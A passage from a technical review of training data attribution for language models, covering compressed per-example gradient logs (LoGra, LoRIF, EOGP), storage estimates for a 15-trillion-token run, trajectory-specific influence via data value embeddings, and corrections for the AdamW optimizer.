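| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

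Smaller stores are faster to search because reading from disk takes most of the time. In a test on GPT-2, LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading gradients.

Smaller gradient stores are no faster to build. For OLMo-3-7B, preparation on one H200 GPU took 68 hours with LoGra and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF, because both methods had to compute every gradient. LoRIF's most accurate OLMo setting makes up for its extra four hours of preparation only after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries.

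### EOGP: choosing directions for unknown queries

LoRIF projects gradients at random. Heo and colleagues instead ask which $k$ numbers best preserve influence if nobody knows the future queries. Their method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), starts from a worst-case objective. For each training example, it considers the query that would make the compressed score most wrong, and it averages the squared error over the training examples:

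$$\mathcal E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{q^\top H_\lambda^{-1}q\,\le\,1}\big(s_i(q)-\hat s_i(q)\big)^2.$$

Here $H_\lambda=G+\lambda I$ is the damped curvature, $s_i(q)$ is the exact influence score without its minus sign, and $\hat s_i(q)$ is the score after compression. The limit on $q$ is necessary because a longer query gradient would make any error larger.

The solution splits the inverse curvature equally between the two gradients. Let $t_i=H_\lambda^{-1/2}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$ and $\tilde q=H_\lambda^{-1/2}q$, so that the influence score is $\tilde q^\top t_i$. Heo and colleagues call these vectors half-whitened. If the compression keeps only certain directions of $t_i$, the worst query points along the part it drops, and the error equals the length of that part. The best directions are therefore those that minimize the average squared length of the dropped part, and principal component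 analysis (PCA) finds them.

If the training gradients match the curvature, a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ contributes $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$ to the average squared length. These contributions sum to the effective dimension from the theory of random projection. In the earlier example with five curvatures and damping of 1, the top two directions account for 76% of that sum. Without damping, every direction would contribute 1, so PCA could not rank them.

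The objective limits the average error, so rare examples can still get badly wrong scores. In the example with C and D, PCA would keep the common direction. C's score would stay at 0.95, but D's would change from 1.09 to −0.95, making a helpful example look harmful. In practice, EOGP reduces this risk by keeping many directions.

PCA on full gradients is too expensive for a large model. For the OLMo 2 models, EOGP approximates it as follows:

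1. Fit EK-FAC at the finished checkpoint. In each layer, keep the 262,144 directions with the largest corrected eigenvalues, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its damped curvature.
2. Compute these coordinates for 10,000 training examples and use PCA to find the best $k$ combinations of them, with $k$ between 256 and 8,192 per layer.
3. For each training example, store the sign of each of the $k$ numbers and one scale per layer, equal to their average absolute value.
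4. Transform each query gradient in the same way, but without rounding it, and multiply its inner product with the stored signs by the scale.

For example, the numbers $(0.9,-0.2,0.4,-0.5)$ become the signs $(+,-,+,-)$ and a scale of 0.5. For a query of $(1,-1,0.5,0)$, the exact inner product is 1.3, and the one-bit version gives $0.5\times2.5=1.25$.

### Retraining tests on GPT-2

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested EOGP against retraining. They compared it with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF, storing between 12 KB and 1,536 KB per example. With 96 KB, EOGP had a higher LDS than any of the other three had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to K-FAC with uncompressed gradients of 162 MB. Removing the examples that EOGP ranked highest also raised the retrained model's perplexity more than removing those chosen by the other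 compression methods.

The other methods used 16-bit numbers in the main comparison, so part of EOGP's advantage came from rounding. But EOGP also had the highest LDS when every method stored one-bit signs. The next table shows the correlation between each method's one-bit and 16-bit scores.

| Method | 12 KB per example | 96 KB per example |
|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 |
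| LoGra, random projection | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | −0.21 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening makes the numbers in a sketch closer in size, so a sign and a shared scale describe them better. Another likely cause is that LoGra and GraSS apply the inverse curvature after compression, which can magnify rounding errors in directions of low curvature. QLESS avoids this problem because it compares sketches without inverse curvature. So although one-bit sketches work in QLESS, rounding a LoGra log to signs may not be safe.

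### Agreement with EK-FAC on OLMo 2

For OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only how well compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's rankings. They used 100 queries, 1,000 fine-tuning examples and gradients from the finished checkpoints. For all four models, EOGP matched EK-FAC's rankings more closely than the other compression methods did at equal storage. With less than 16 KB per example, it remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

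Agreement with EK-FAC is weaker evidence than retraining, since a method can also reproduce EK-FAC's errors. EOGP uses EK-FAC to choose its directions, which might give it an unfair advantage. To check this, Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same half-whitening on the 7-billion-parameter model, and EOGP still agreed with EK-FAC much better than they did. Ranking 1,000 candidates is also much easier than finding a few influential texts among billions.

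With 2,048 directions per layer, each example's stored gradient takes 115.6 KB for the 32-billion-parameter model, about 1/540,000 the size of the full gradient. The PCA matrices take another 481 GB, however many examples the log contains. With 256 directions per layer, the matrices take about 60 GB.

### The arithmetic for 15 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Choe and colleagues needed 3.5 TB to store LoGra sketches for 1 billion tokens, so a log for 15 trillion would take 15,000 times as much, or about 52 PB. EOGP takes 115.6 KB for each 4,096-token sequence. The 15 trillion tokens make 3.66 billion such sequences, so an EOGP log would take about 420 TB.

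Much of this 124-fold difference comes from text length, because a sketch takes the same space for a long text as for a short one. If the texts in the LoGra test were 512 tokens long, as in the same paper's GPT-2 tests, each sketch took about 1.8 MB. With texts of equal length, EOGP's log is only about 16 times smaller. The table applies several published sketch sizes to both lengths and includes the store that Chang and colleagues built for their 8-billion-parameter model.

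| Sketch | Size per text | One per 4,096 tokens | One per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, Llama3-8B | 1.8 MB | 6.6 PB | 52 PB |
| LoRIF, OLMo-3-7B, factor 16 | 316 KB | 1.2 PB | 9.3 PB |
| Chang and colleagues, 8B model | 238 KB | 0.87 PB | 7.0 PB |
| EOGP, OLMo 2 32B | 116 KB | 0.42 PB | 3.4 PB |
| LoRIF, OLMo-3-7B, factor 128 | 40 KB | 0.14 PB | 1.2 PB |

These totals assume a single pass over the data, no backup copies, and sketches as long as those in the smaller tests. They leave out checkpoints and shared matrices. The texts in Chang and colleagues' corpus average about 440 tokens, so a sketch of a 4,096-token sequence would combine the gradients of about nine such texts. Storing a separate EOGP sketch for each 440-token text would bring the total to about 4 PB.

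Searching more sketches also raises the highest chance score. With random projection, the highest score among 3.66 billion unrelated examples is about 6.3 standard errors above zero, compared with 4.9 among a million. Sketches need to be about 1.7 times as long to bring that score down to the same absolute level as with a million examples.

Choe and colleagues put the price of 1 TB of cloud storage at about \$0.03 an hour in 2024, compared with about \$4 for an A100 GPU. At that price, a 420 TB log costs about \$110,000 a year and a 52 PB log about \$14 million. If training lasted 60 days, the software would have to write about 80 MB per second for the smaller log and 10 GB per second for the larger one. Searching is harder, because one server would need about two days to read 420 TB and nine months to read 52 PB at the speed of LoGra's OLMo-3-7B test, about 2.2 GB per second. Splitting the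 420 TB log across 100 servers would cut the reading time to about half an hour.

Building the same log after training would cost far more than storing it. With the 32-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues' software took 0.247 seconds on one B200 GPU to process each text of about 500 tokens. At that speed, processing 15 trillion tokens would take about 2 million GPU-hours.

### Sampling examples and layers

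Logging a random 1% of sequences would cut the log from 420 TB to 4.2 TB. The sample can show which kinds of data influence a behaviour on average, but it may miss a small group of texts. If 500 sequences contribute to a behaviour, a 1% sample contains about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. If only ten contribute, that chance is about 90%. A developer could log every sequence from sources that seem risky and a small sample of the rest.

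Logging fewer layers saves space without dropping any examples. The code that Choe and colleagues published for their language-model experiments logs only MLP layers. In OLMo 2 32B, these are three of the seven linear layers in each block, so EOGP's log would shrink from 420 TB to about 180 TB. But the log would miss any influence through the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Storing shorter sketches for every layer would save as much space, but the papers do not compare the two options.

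### The largest store documented so far

The largest published gradient store appears to be the index Chang and colleagues built after training, which takes up 87 TB for 160 billion tokens. It covers about 1% as many tokens as the 15-trillion-token calculation.

Memory limits kept the sketches to 65,536 numbers per example. At that length, accuracy had begun to level off for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters but was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore need longer sketches, which would raise the totals above.

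No developer appears to have publicly reported keeping per-example gradient sketches from a frontier model's training run, though a company could keep such a log without announcing it.

### Fitted directions during training

Heo and colleagues fit EOGP's directions at the finished checkpoint, which does not exist until training ends. None of the papers tests a fitted basis (a set of directions chosen from data) on gradients recorded during training, so the consequences described here are inferences from how the methods work.

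The developer could fit the basis early in training and keep it fixed. All sketches would then use the same directions, but later gradients may point elsewhere. Suppose early gradients involve only the first of two parameters and later ones only the second. A basis with one direction, fitted early, would record zero for every later gradient, and nobody could recover those gradients from the log. A random projection would record both kinds of gradient, with noise. A fixed basis also can't cover the steps before it is fitted, unless the developer takes it from another model with the same architecture.

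Refreshing the basis at intervals would help it track the model as it changes, but the developer would have to save every version and compress each query separately for each stretch of training. Ten sets of PCA matrices for the 32-billion-parameter model take only 4.8 TB, about 1% of the 420 TB log. Each refresh would also need a new EK-FAC fit and gradients for about 10,000 examples. The PCA step itself took 18 minutes on one B200.

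Applying the PCA matrices during training may be harder, because they take up 481 GB and do not fit on one GPU. EOGP's software saves the coordinates from its first stage and then applies the matrices one layer at a time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these coordinates take about 235 MB per example, or 235 GB for a batch of 1,000. A developer would probably have to use fewer directions or spread the matrices across many GPUs.

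Heo and colleagues also describe EOGP-R, which replaces the PCA step with a random transform that needs no stored matrix. EOGP-R's first step still uses EK-FAC's directions, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

LoRIF's stored vectors do avoid it, because the projection is random and the software computes each pair of vectors from a single example. The software can fit the curvature directions later from the stored vectors, although vectors from distant training steps would mix the curvature of different versions of the model. One-bit random sketches also work from the first step, but they suit plain inner products better than inverse curvature.

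Applying the curvature before the random projection may not solve this. On OLMo 2 7B, LoGra and GraSS generally agreed less with EK-FAC with half-whitening before projection than with curvature estimated afterwards. That experiment half-whitened both the training and the query gradients, so the result may differ if the software applies the full inverse curvature to the query gradient alone.

Random sketches could also serve as a temporary buffer. The software could store full-precision sketches for 1% of the run, fit PCA to them, keep only the signs of the new coordinates, and delete the originals. With LoGra sketches of 1.8 MB per 4,096-token sequence, the buffer would take about 66 TB. The PCA directions would come from gradients the model produced during that part of training, but PCA could not restore anything the random projection had lost.

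## Does it matter when in training a gradient is recorded?

An example's gradient changes as the model learns, and so does the amount of training left that could erase the example's effect. The ordinary influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two copies of a text the same score even if one appeared in the first hour of training and the other in the last. Language models often train on each text only once, so its position in the run can matter a lot. To estimate how one example affected the model at one step, a developer needs the gradient from that step and some record of every step after it.

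### Dropping one example from one step

The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is how the final model would change if one example were left out of one training step. Everything else stays the same, including the starting parameters and the order of the later batches. If training ends at $\theta_T$ with the example and at $\theta'_T$ without it, the effect on a query measure $f$ is $f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)$.

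*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced the idea as SGD-influence, named after stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It defines the effect of dropping an example from every training step that uses it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of dropping it from a single step. The two definitions agree when training makes a single pass over the data, because each example is then used only once.

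Both definitions assume that the later data stays fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers cases where this assumption fails because the learner affects its own future data. For example, when a model trains on its own outputs, dropping an example could change those outputs and therefore what the model learns from next.

### The unrolled formula

Removing example $z$ from step $s$ takes one term out of that step's update. Right afterwards, the two versions of the model differ by

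$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate (the step size) and $B$ is the batch size. At each later step $k$, both versions train on the same batch from slightly different parameters. Their average gradients differ by about $H_k\delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of that batch's average loss. The gap therefore becomes

$$\delta_{k+1}\approx\delta_k-\eta_kH_k\delta_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\delta_k.$$

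Repeating this until the last step and multiplying by the query gradient gives the unrolled formula:

$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

In a model with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step keeps $1-0.1\times2=80\%$ of an earlier update's effect, so about 11% remains after ten steps. The effect shrinks because the later steps pull the parameter towards the same minimum with or without that update.

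A large gradient early in training can therefore have little lasting effect. The earlier one-parameter model started at 0 and ended at 3, and its training example had a gradient of −3 at the first step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, dropping the example from that step initially lowers the parameter by 0.3, but after 50 more steps the difference is only 0.0015. An inner product with the logged gradient would not account for this decay. TracIn, an older method that sums inner products from several checkpoints, does not account for it either.

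Effects can also grow when the loss has negative curvature. With a curvature of −0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, an effect grows by a factor of 1.005 at each step, or about 147 over 1,000 steps.

### When the ordinary influence function agrees

Now suppose that the example appears at every step, and that its gradient and the curvature never change. Dropping it from the last step contributes 0.1 times its gradient, dropping it from the step before contributes 0.08 times, and so on. The contributions add up to

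$$0.1\times(1+0.8+0.64+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.8}=0.5,$$

which is the inverse of the curvature, 2. With endless repeats, the unrolled formula gives the ordinary influence function.

Wang and colleagues reach the same result for many parameters by averaging over all the steps at which an example could have appeared. They assume a long run, a constant learning rate, and parameters and curvature that stay close to their final values throughout. Pretraining breaks these assumptions most clearly near the start, when the model changes fastest.

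Flat directions need an especially long run, for the same reason that LiSSA converges slowly in them.

### Retracing every step

Hara and colleagues calculate the unrolled formula backwards. During training, their software saves the parameters, learning rate and list of examples at every step. After training, it starts with the query gradient at the last step, scores the examples in that batch, multiplies the query gradient by $I-\eta_kH_k$, and repeats the process with the result one step earlier.

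The tests used 200 training examples from each of three data sets, so that the researchers could measure each example's true effect by retraining without it. For tiny neural networks, the method's estimates had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.45 to 0.75 with the true effects, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for the ordinary influence function.

In a larger test on two image data sets, removing the examples the method marked as harmful improved accuracy. Retracing only the last of 20 epochs worked about as well as retracing all of them. But the retraining also left the examples out only in the last epoch, so this result provides little evidence about early training.

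Saving the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 PB. Each new query would also require working backward through the whole run again.

### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues run the backward calculation for each training example instead of for each query. For each example, they once compute everything in the unrolled formula except the query gradient, and they save the result, which they call a data value embedding.

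The method uses sketches captured during training, with the same two-sided projection as LoGra. After training, it works backwards through the log and keeps a running matrix $M$ that summarises all the later steps. If $g_{s,z}$ is the sketch of example $z$ at step $s$, the embedding and the matrix for the preceding step are

$$e_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}(I-M_s)\,g_{s,z},\qquad M_{s-1}=M_s+\sum_{z\in\text{batch }s}e_s(z)\,g_{s,z}^\top.$$

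At the last step, $M=0$, because no later training can change the effect. At each earlier step, $I-M_s$ equals the product of the later factors in the unrolled formula, with each batch's Hessian replaced by the average of $gg^\top$ over its examples. The recursion needs only the sketches, learning rates and batch order, so it requires no further forward or backward passes through the model. To answer a query, the software sketches the query gradient at the final checkpoint and takes that sketch's inner product with each embedding.

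The table lists three training steps in the order the recursion processes them. Each step uses one example and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Gradient | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.12, 0) |

The examples at steps 1 and 3 have identical gradients, but the one at step 3 reduces the embedding of the one at step 1 by 40%. The example at step 2 keeps its full effect because no later example has a gradient in the same direction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing, which loses influence if similar texts follow it and keeps more if it remains one of the few on the subject.

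The recursion runs one step at a time, which is slow for a long run. Wang and colleagues therefore split training into segments, process them in parallel, and save one matrix per segment that carries an effect from the segment's start to its end. Multiplying these matrices connects the segments and gives each example's influence on intermediate checkpoints, so a developer can follow that influence as training continues.

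### What the embeddings approximate

The unrolled formula assumes that the removal changes the model only slightly. The embeddings add four more approximations:

- The empirical Fisher matrix replaces the Hessian, although Wang and colleagues call it the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix.
- The method treats layers as independent and keeps a separate running matrix for each.
- The formula assumes plain SGD, even for models trained with AdamW.
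- Random projection shortens every gradient before the recursion begins.

Projection can make the effect of early data appear to fade too quickly. In the earlier example with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, a learning rate of 0.1 keeps 97.5% of an effect in the flat direction at each step, or 78% after ten steps. A one-number sketch merges the two directions into a single curvature of 4.25, so it keeps only 57.5% per step, or 0.4% after ten. Longer sketches reduce this error, but Wang and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for the projected recursion. They could not run the method on GPT-2 without projection, so their test of sketch length used sketches of 4,096 numbers per layer as the reference.

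### Tests against real removals

Wang and colleagues trained small networks on 10% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then retrained without each of 100 randomly chosen training images in turn, keeping the batch order fixed. For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.818 when they removed an image from the last epoch only, and 0.682 when they removed it from every epoch. A simpler two-layer network also gave high correlations, while the ordinary influence function showed almost none.

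This test was easy because the networks were tiny, the optimizer was plain SGD, and the method used full gradients instead of sketches. The better result also came from removals in the last epoch, when few training steps remained.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) tested longer horizons and larger models. Even with the recursion corrected for AdamW, accuracy fell as the learning rate rose. For a small MNIST network, the rank correlation with the effects of actual removals fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, it fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate to 0.28 at the highest.

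In the MNIST networks, the scores also became less accurate as more training steps remained after the removal. Within a single batch near the end of training, the corrected scores ranked examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates. Each step adds a small error, and later steps carry it forward. Scores for early examples are therefore the least reliable, although an after-training pass also handles those examples worst.

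Better curvature estimates may not solve this problem. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the whole training run by replaying it. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. For a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, this growth multiplies the derivative by more than $10^{50}$. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can only reach about $10^{38}$, and about 45% of the scores overflowed.

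Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was close to chance in two runs, at 0.17 and 0.22. The same method worked well over windows of 100 steps. For a 152-million-parameter model, its median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Plain inner products of gradients from a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero in the windows where the researchers compared the two methods.

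Data value embeddings are unlikely to overflow in this way, because the matrix $gg^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues. With a small enough learning rate, each later step can only shrink the estimated effect or leave it unchanged. The scores can therefore look stable over a full run even where the real effect is unpredictable.

### The speed comparison on Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 GB. They kept 1,024 numbers per linear layer and compared the method with LoGra on one A100 GPU.

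| | LoGra | Data value embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Disk storage | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Examples per second | 41.6 | 667.5 |
| Peak GPU memory | 63.6 GB | 64.6 GB in training, 0.84 GB afterwards |

The two timings behind the 16-fold difference in speed cover different amounts of work. LoGra's includes computing every gradient again at the final checkpoint. The timing for data value embeddings appears to cover only the backward recursion over stored sketches and leave out the time spent capturing them. Wang and colleagues argue that capturing the sketches adds almost no time if the software writes to disk in the background.

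The advantage is smaller if capturing gradients slows training. If capture adds 17% to training time, as EleutherAI measured for Bergson, and training runs at about the speed of LoGra's pass, capture would add about 4.1 milliseconds per example and the recursion 1.5, compared with 24 for LoGra. Data value embeddings would still be about four times faster.

### Three phases of influence

Wang and colleagues used the Pythia embeddings to estimate how much each training batch affected the final model's loss on held-out text. The average influence went through three phases:

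1. It was very high during a short warm-up of about 2,000 steps.
2. It then fell and stayed low through the early and middle part of training.
3. It rose gradually towards the end.

The earliest gradients are so large that much of their effect survives later training. Gradients in the middle are about as large as those at the end, but more of their effect is forgotten because more training follows them.

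The scores are divided by the learning rate, which makes batches easier to compare but changes the shape of the curve. The learning rate rose from near zero during the same first 2,000 steps and later declined, so the effects of the first and last batches are smaller than they appear on the curve. The calculation also treats AdamW as SGD. Nobody retrained Pythia with individual examples removed to check the scores.

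GPT-2 showed the same three phases when trained from scratch on 1% of the Pile or on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When training on the Pile started from pretrained GPT-2, the final rise disappeared. The phases may therefore depend on the weights training starts from, and these results don't establish that larger models generally go through them.

An experiment on data selection gives some support that doesn't rely on the embeddings. Wang and colleagues chose batches whose gradients matched those of held-out text, either throughout training or only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. Choosing batches only in those two periods kept 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout. However, the experiment measured the benefit of choosing whole batches, not the effect of removing one text.

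Another measure of influence gives a different result for the middle of training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used full Pythia runs of 300 billion tokens to estimate how far each example's update moved a model towards its final parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and was lower at both ends. Both results can be right, because an update can move the model towards its final parameters even if later updates would have made up for its absence.

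An example's influence can also change direction. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. They also found that removing an example only during its period of greatest estimated influence changed the loss more than removing it at other times. They warn that a total over the whole run can hide such effects, because help at one stage may cancel harm at another. A log with step numbers lets a developer examine each stage separately.

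### Which questions need a training-time log?

| Question | Suitable record |
|---|---|
| Did the early or the late copy of a text have more effect? | Gradients from both steps, and the later training |
| Did the order of the data change what the model retained? | Gradients or closely spaced checkpoints throughout the run |
| Did a text from the first few thousand steps have a lasting effect? | Early gradients, and the later training |
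| Which kinds of data usually support a behaviour? | The final checkpoint may be enough |
| What would one more step on this text do now? | The final checkpoint |

The ordinary influence function suits questions about the usual effect of data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that this function can approximate how a change in the data shifts the range of models that training might produce. A trajectory-specific score applies to one run. In the arithmetic experiments, rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Patterns for whole types of data, such as worked examples, did carry over between runs. A developer investigating one deployed model may want the score for the run that produced it, while someone choosing data for the next model should rely on the broader patterns.

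The order of training data may matter less for a model's overall development than for the influence of a single text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on data in random order and in three curriculum orders. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases under all four orderings, and the differences in training stability between orderings were smaller in larger models.

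The strongest reason to log gradients during training is to measure the influence of data seen early. Nishida and colleagues compared exact contributions with estimates from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using a 70-million-parameter model. The correlation was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000, and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. Late in training, gradients computed from a nearby checkpoint are a good substitute for those recorded at each step. Early in training, the developer needs either a log or much more frequent checkpoints, which SOURCE and similar methods can also use.

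Logging only the early steps isn't enough to estimate their effect on the finished model, because the recursion also depends on the later training. Logging a random 1% of later examples as well could be enough if the software counted each one 100 times in the running matrix, although this would add noise.

A developer who can rerun training may not need a gradient log. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines many queries, so that a few replays can estimate the influence of every training example on all of them. The paper tests the method on a small image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. Replay avoids the errors from compressing gradients, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model and can still overflow over a long run.

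The evidence so far supports using trajectory-specific scores mainly over short stretches of training. If a behaviour appears between two nearby checkpoints, a developer can use the later one as the endpoint and run the recursion over only the steps between them. Tracing the behaviour back to the first days of a long pretraining run would require predictions over far more steps than any of these methods has handled accurately.

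## What must be recorded about the optimizer?

Data value embeddings treat training as plain gradient descent, in which each gradient changes the parameters directly. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which averages gradients over many steps and rescales each parameter's update separately. Two examples with gradients of the same size can therefore change the model by very different amounts. A developer needs a record of the optimizer as well as the gradients to work out how each example changed the model.

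### How AdamW turns a gradient into an update

For every parameter, AdamW keeps two running averages, known as moments: $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square. If $g_k$ is the average gradient of the batch at step $k$, then

$$m_k=\beta_1m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_k,\qquad v_k=\beta_2v_{k-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_k^2,$$

and the new parameters are

$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_kw)\,\theta_k-\eta_k\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\epsilon}.$$

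Here $w$ is the weight decay, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately.

The first average gives AdamW its momentum. With $\beta_1=0.9$, a gradient contributes 10% of its weight to the update at its own step, 9% to the next, 8.1% to the one after, and so on. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_k}$ puts the updates to all parameters on a common scale, so a parameter whose gradients are always near 100 and one whose gradients are always near 0.01 both move by about $\eta_k$ per step. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

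### What the plain formula gets wrong

Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Example E has gradient (10, 0) and example F has gradient (0, 0.5). Plain inner products give E a score of 10 and F a score of 0.5. AdamW's scaling turns the gradients into (1, 0) and (0, 5), so E scores 1, F scores 5, and the ranking reverses.

The plain formula also gives each example its full weight immediately. Under AdamW with $\beta_1=0.9$, an example in the last batch contributes only 10% of its weight, because training ends before later updates can apply the rest. An example from ten steps earlier contributes 69%.

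An example also changes $v$, which changes how far the other gradients move the model. At the first step, the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so each parameter moves by about $\eta$ however large its gradient is. Dropping an example from that batch therefore changes the first update only for parameters whose average gradient changes sign.

Weight decay gradually erases the effects of early updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, it alone would shrink such an effect to 5% of its size over 100,000 steps.

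### AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of trajectory-based scores into three classes:

- Config-level error arises when the formula does not match how the model was trained, for example if it assumes the wrong optimizer or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the formula, mainly from treating the effect of a removal as linear.
- System-level error comes from rounding and from small differences between GPU runs. It affects retraining too, and it was small in their tests.

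A formula can match the learning rates and batches by reading them from the training record. The optimizer is harder to match, and the paper identifies it as the main source of config-level error. Its method, AdamW-influence, corrects this by tracking how a removal changes the parameters and both moments together. Let $\delta\theta$, $\delta m$ and $\delta v$ be those changes. Leaving out the corrections marked by hats, they follow

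$$\begin{aligned}\delta m_k&=\beta_1\,\delta m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\delta g_k,\\ \delta v_k&=\beta_2\,\delta v_{k-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k\,\delta g_k,\\ \delta\theta_{k+1}&=(1-\eta_kw)\,\delta\theta_k-\eta_k\Big[\frac{\delta m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\epsilon}-\frac{m_k\,\delta v_k}{2\sqrt{v_k}\,(\sqrt{v_k}+\epsilon)^2}\Big].\end{aligned}$$

All products and divisions are again elementwise. At the step where the example is removed, $\delta g_k$ is the negative of that example's share of the batch gradient. At every later step, $\delta g_k = H_k\,\delta\theta_k$, as in the unrolled formula.

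Like data value embeddings, the method works backwards with a running matrix. For $p$ parameters, this matrix has $p$ rows and $3p$ columns, because a change in any of the three quantities can affect the final model. The method takes three times the memory and computation of the plain version, but the result stored for each example is the same length.

The last equation divides by $\sqrt{v_k}$, so its result can become very large for a parameter that has received almost no gradient. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they differentiated exactly through AdamW in their arithmetic experiments, so they added a small constant to $v$ inside the square root. With a constant of zero, some scores were infinite or undefined. A constant of $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96 over a short window, and one of $10^{-4}$ stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all. The constant changes training,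 so a developer has to choose it before the run.

### Is plain gradient descent a good enough stand-in?

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with the effects of actual removals. The table shows rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Training run | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 48 steps | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 48 steps | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
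| Llama 3.2-1B, 64 steps | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 64 steps | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Small convolutional network, 78 steps | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| Small convolutional network, 78 steps | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |

The correction helped in every setting, but by widely varying amounts. For a simpler network on the same digit images, the plain formula reached 0.715 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, against 0.786 for AdamW-influence. When the researchers trained that network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the plain formula scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer that trained the model.

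Other evidence on the plain stand-in is mixed. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the stand-in's correlation with true contributions under Adam as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. In tests on language models by Deng and colleagues, the stand-in lost about half of the achievable correlation even in runs of fewer than 70 steps, which is a good reason to avoid it for these models.

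### Why the error grows

Even with the right optimizer, AdamW-influence has some error because it treats each removal as a very small change and estimates its effect linearly. The error introduced at each step grows roughly with the square of the change. A higher learning rate makes each change larger, and the errors add up over the remaining steps.

In the GPT-2 tests, the two causes reinforced each other. Using texts of 256 tokens, Deng and colleagues doubled the amount of data, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation barely changed at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, going from 0.81 to 0.79, but at $10^{-4}$ it fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

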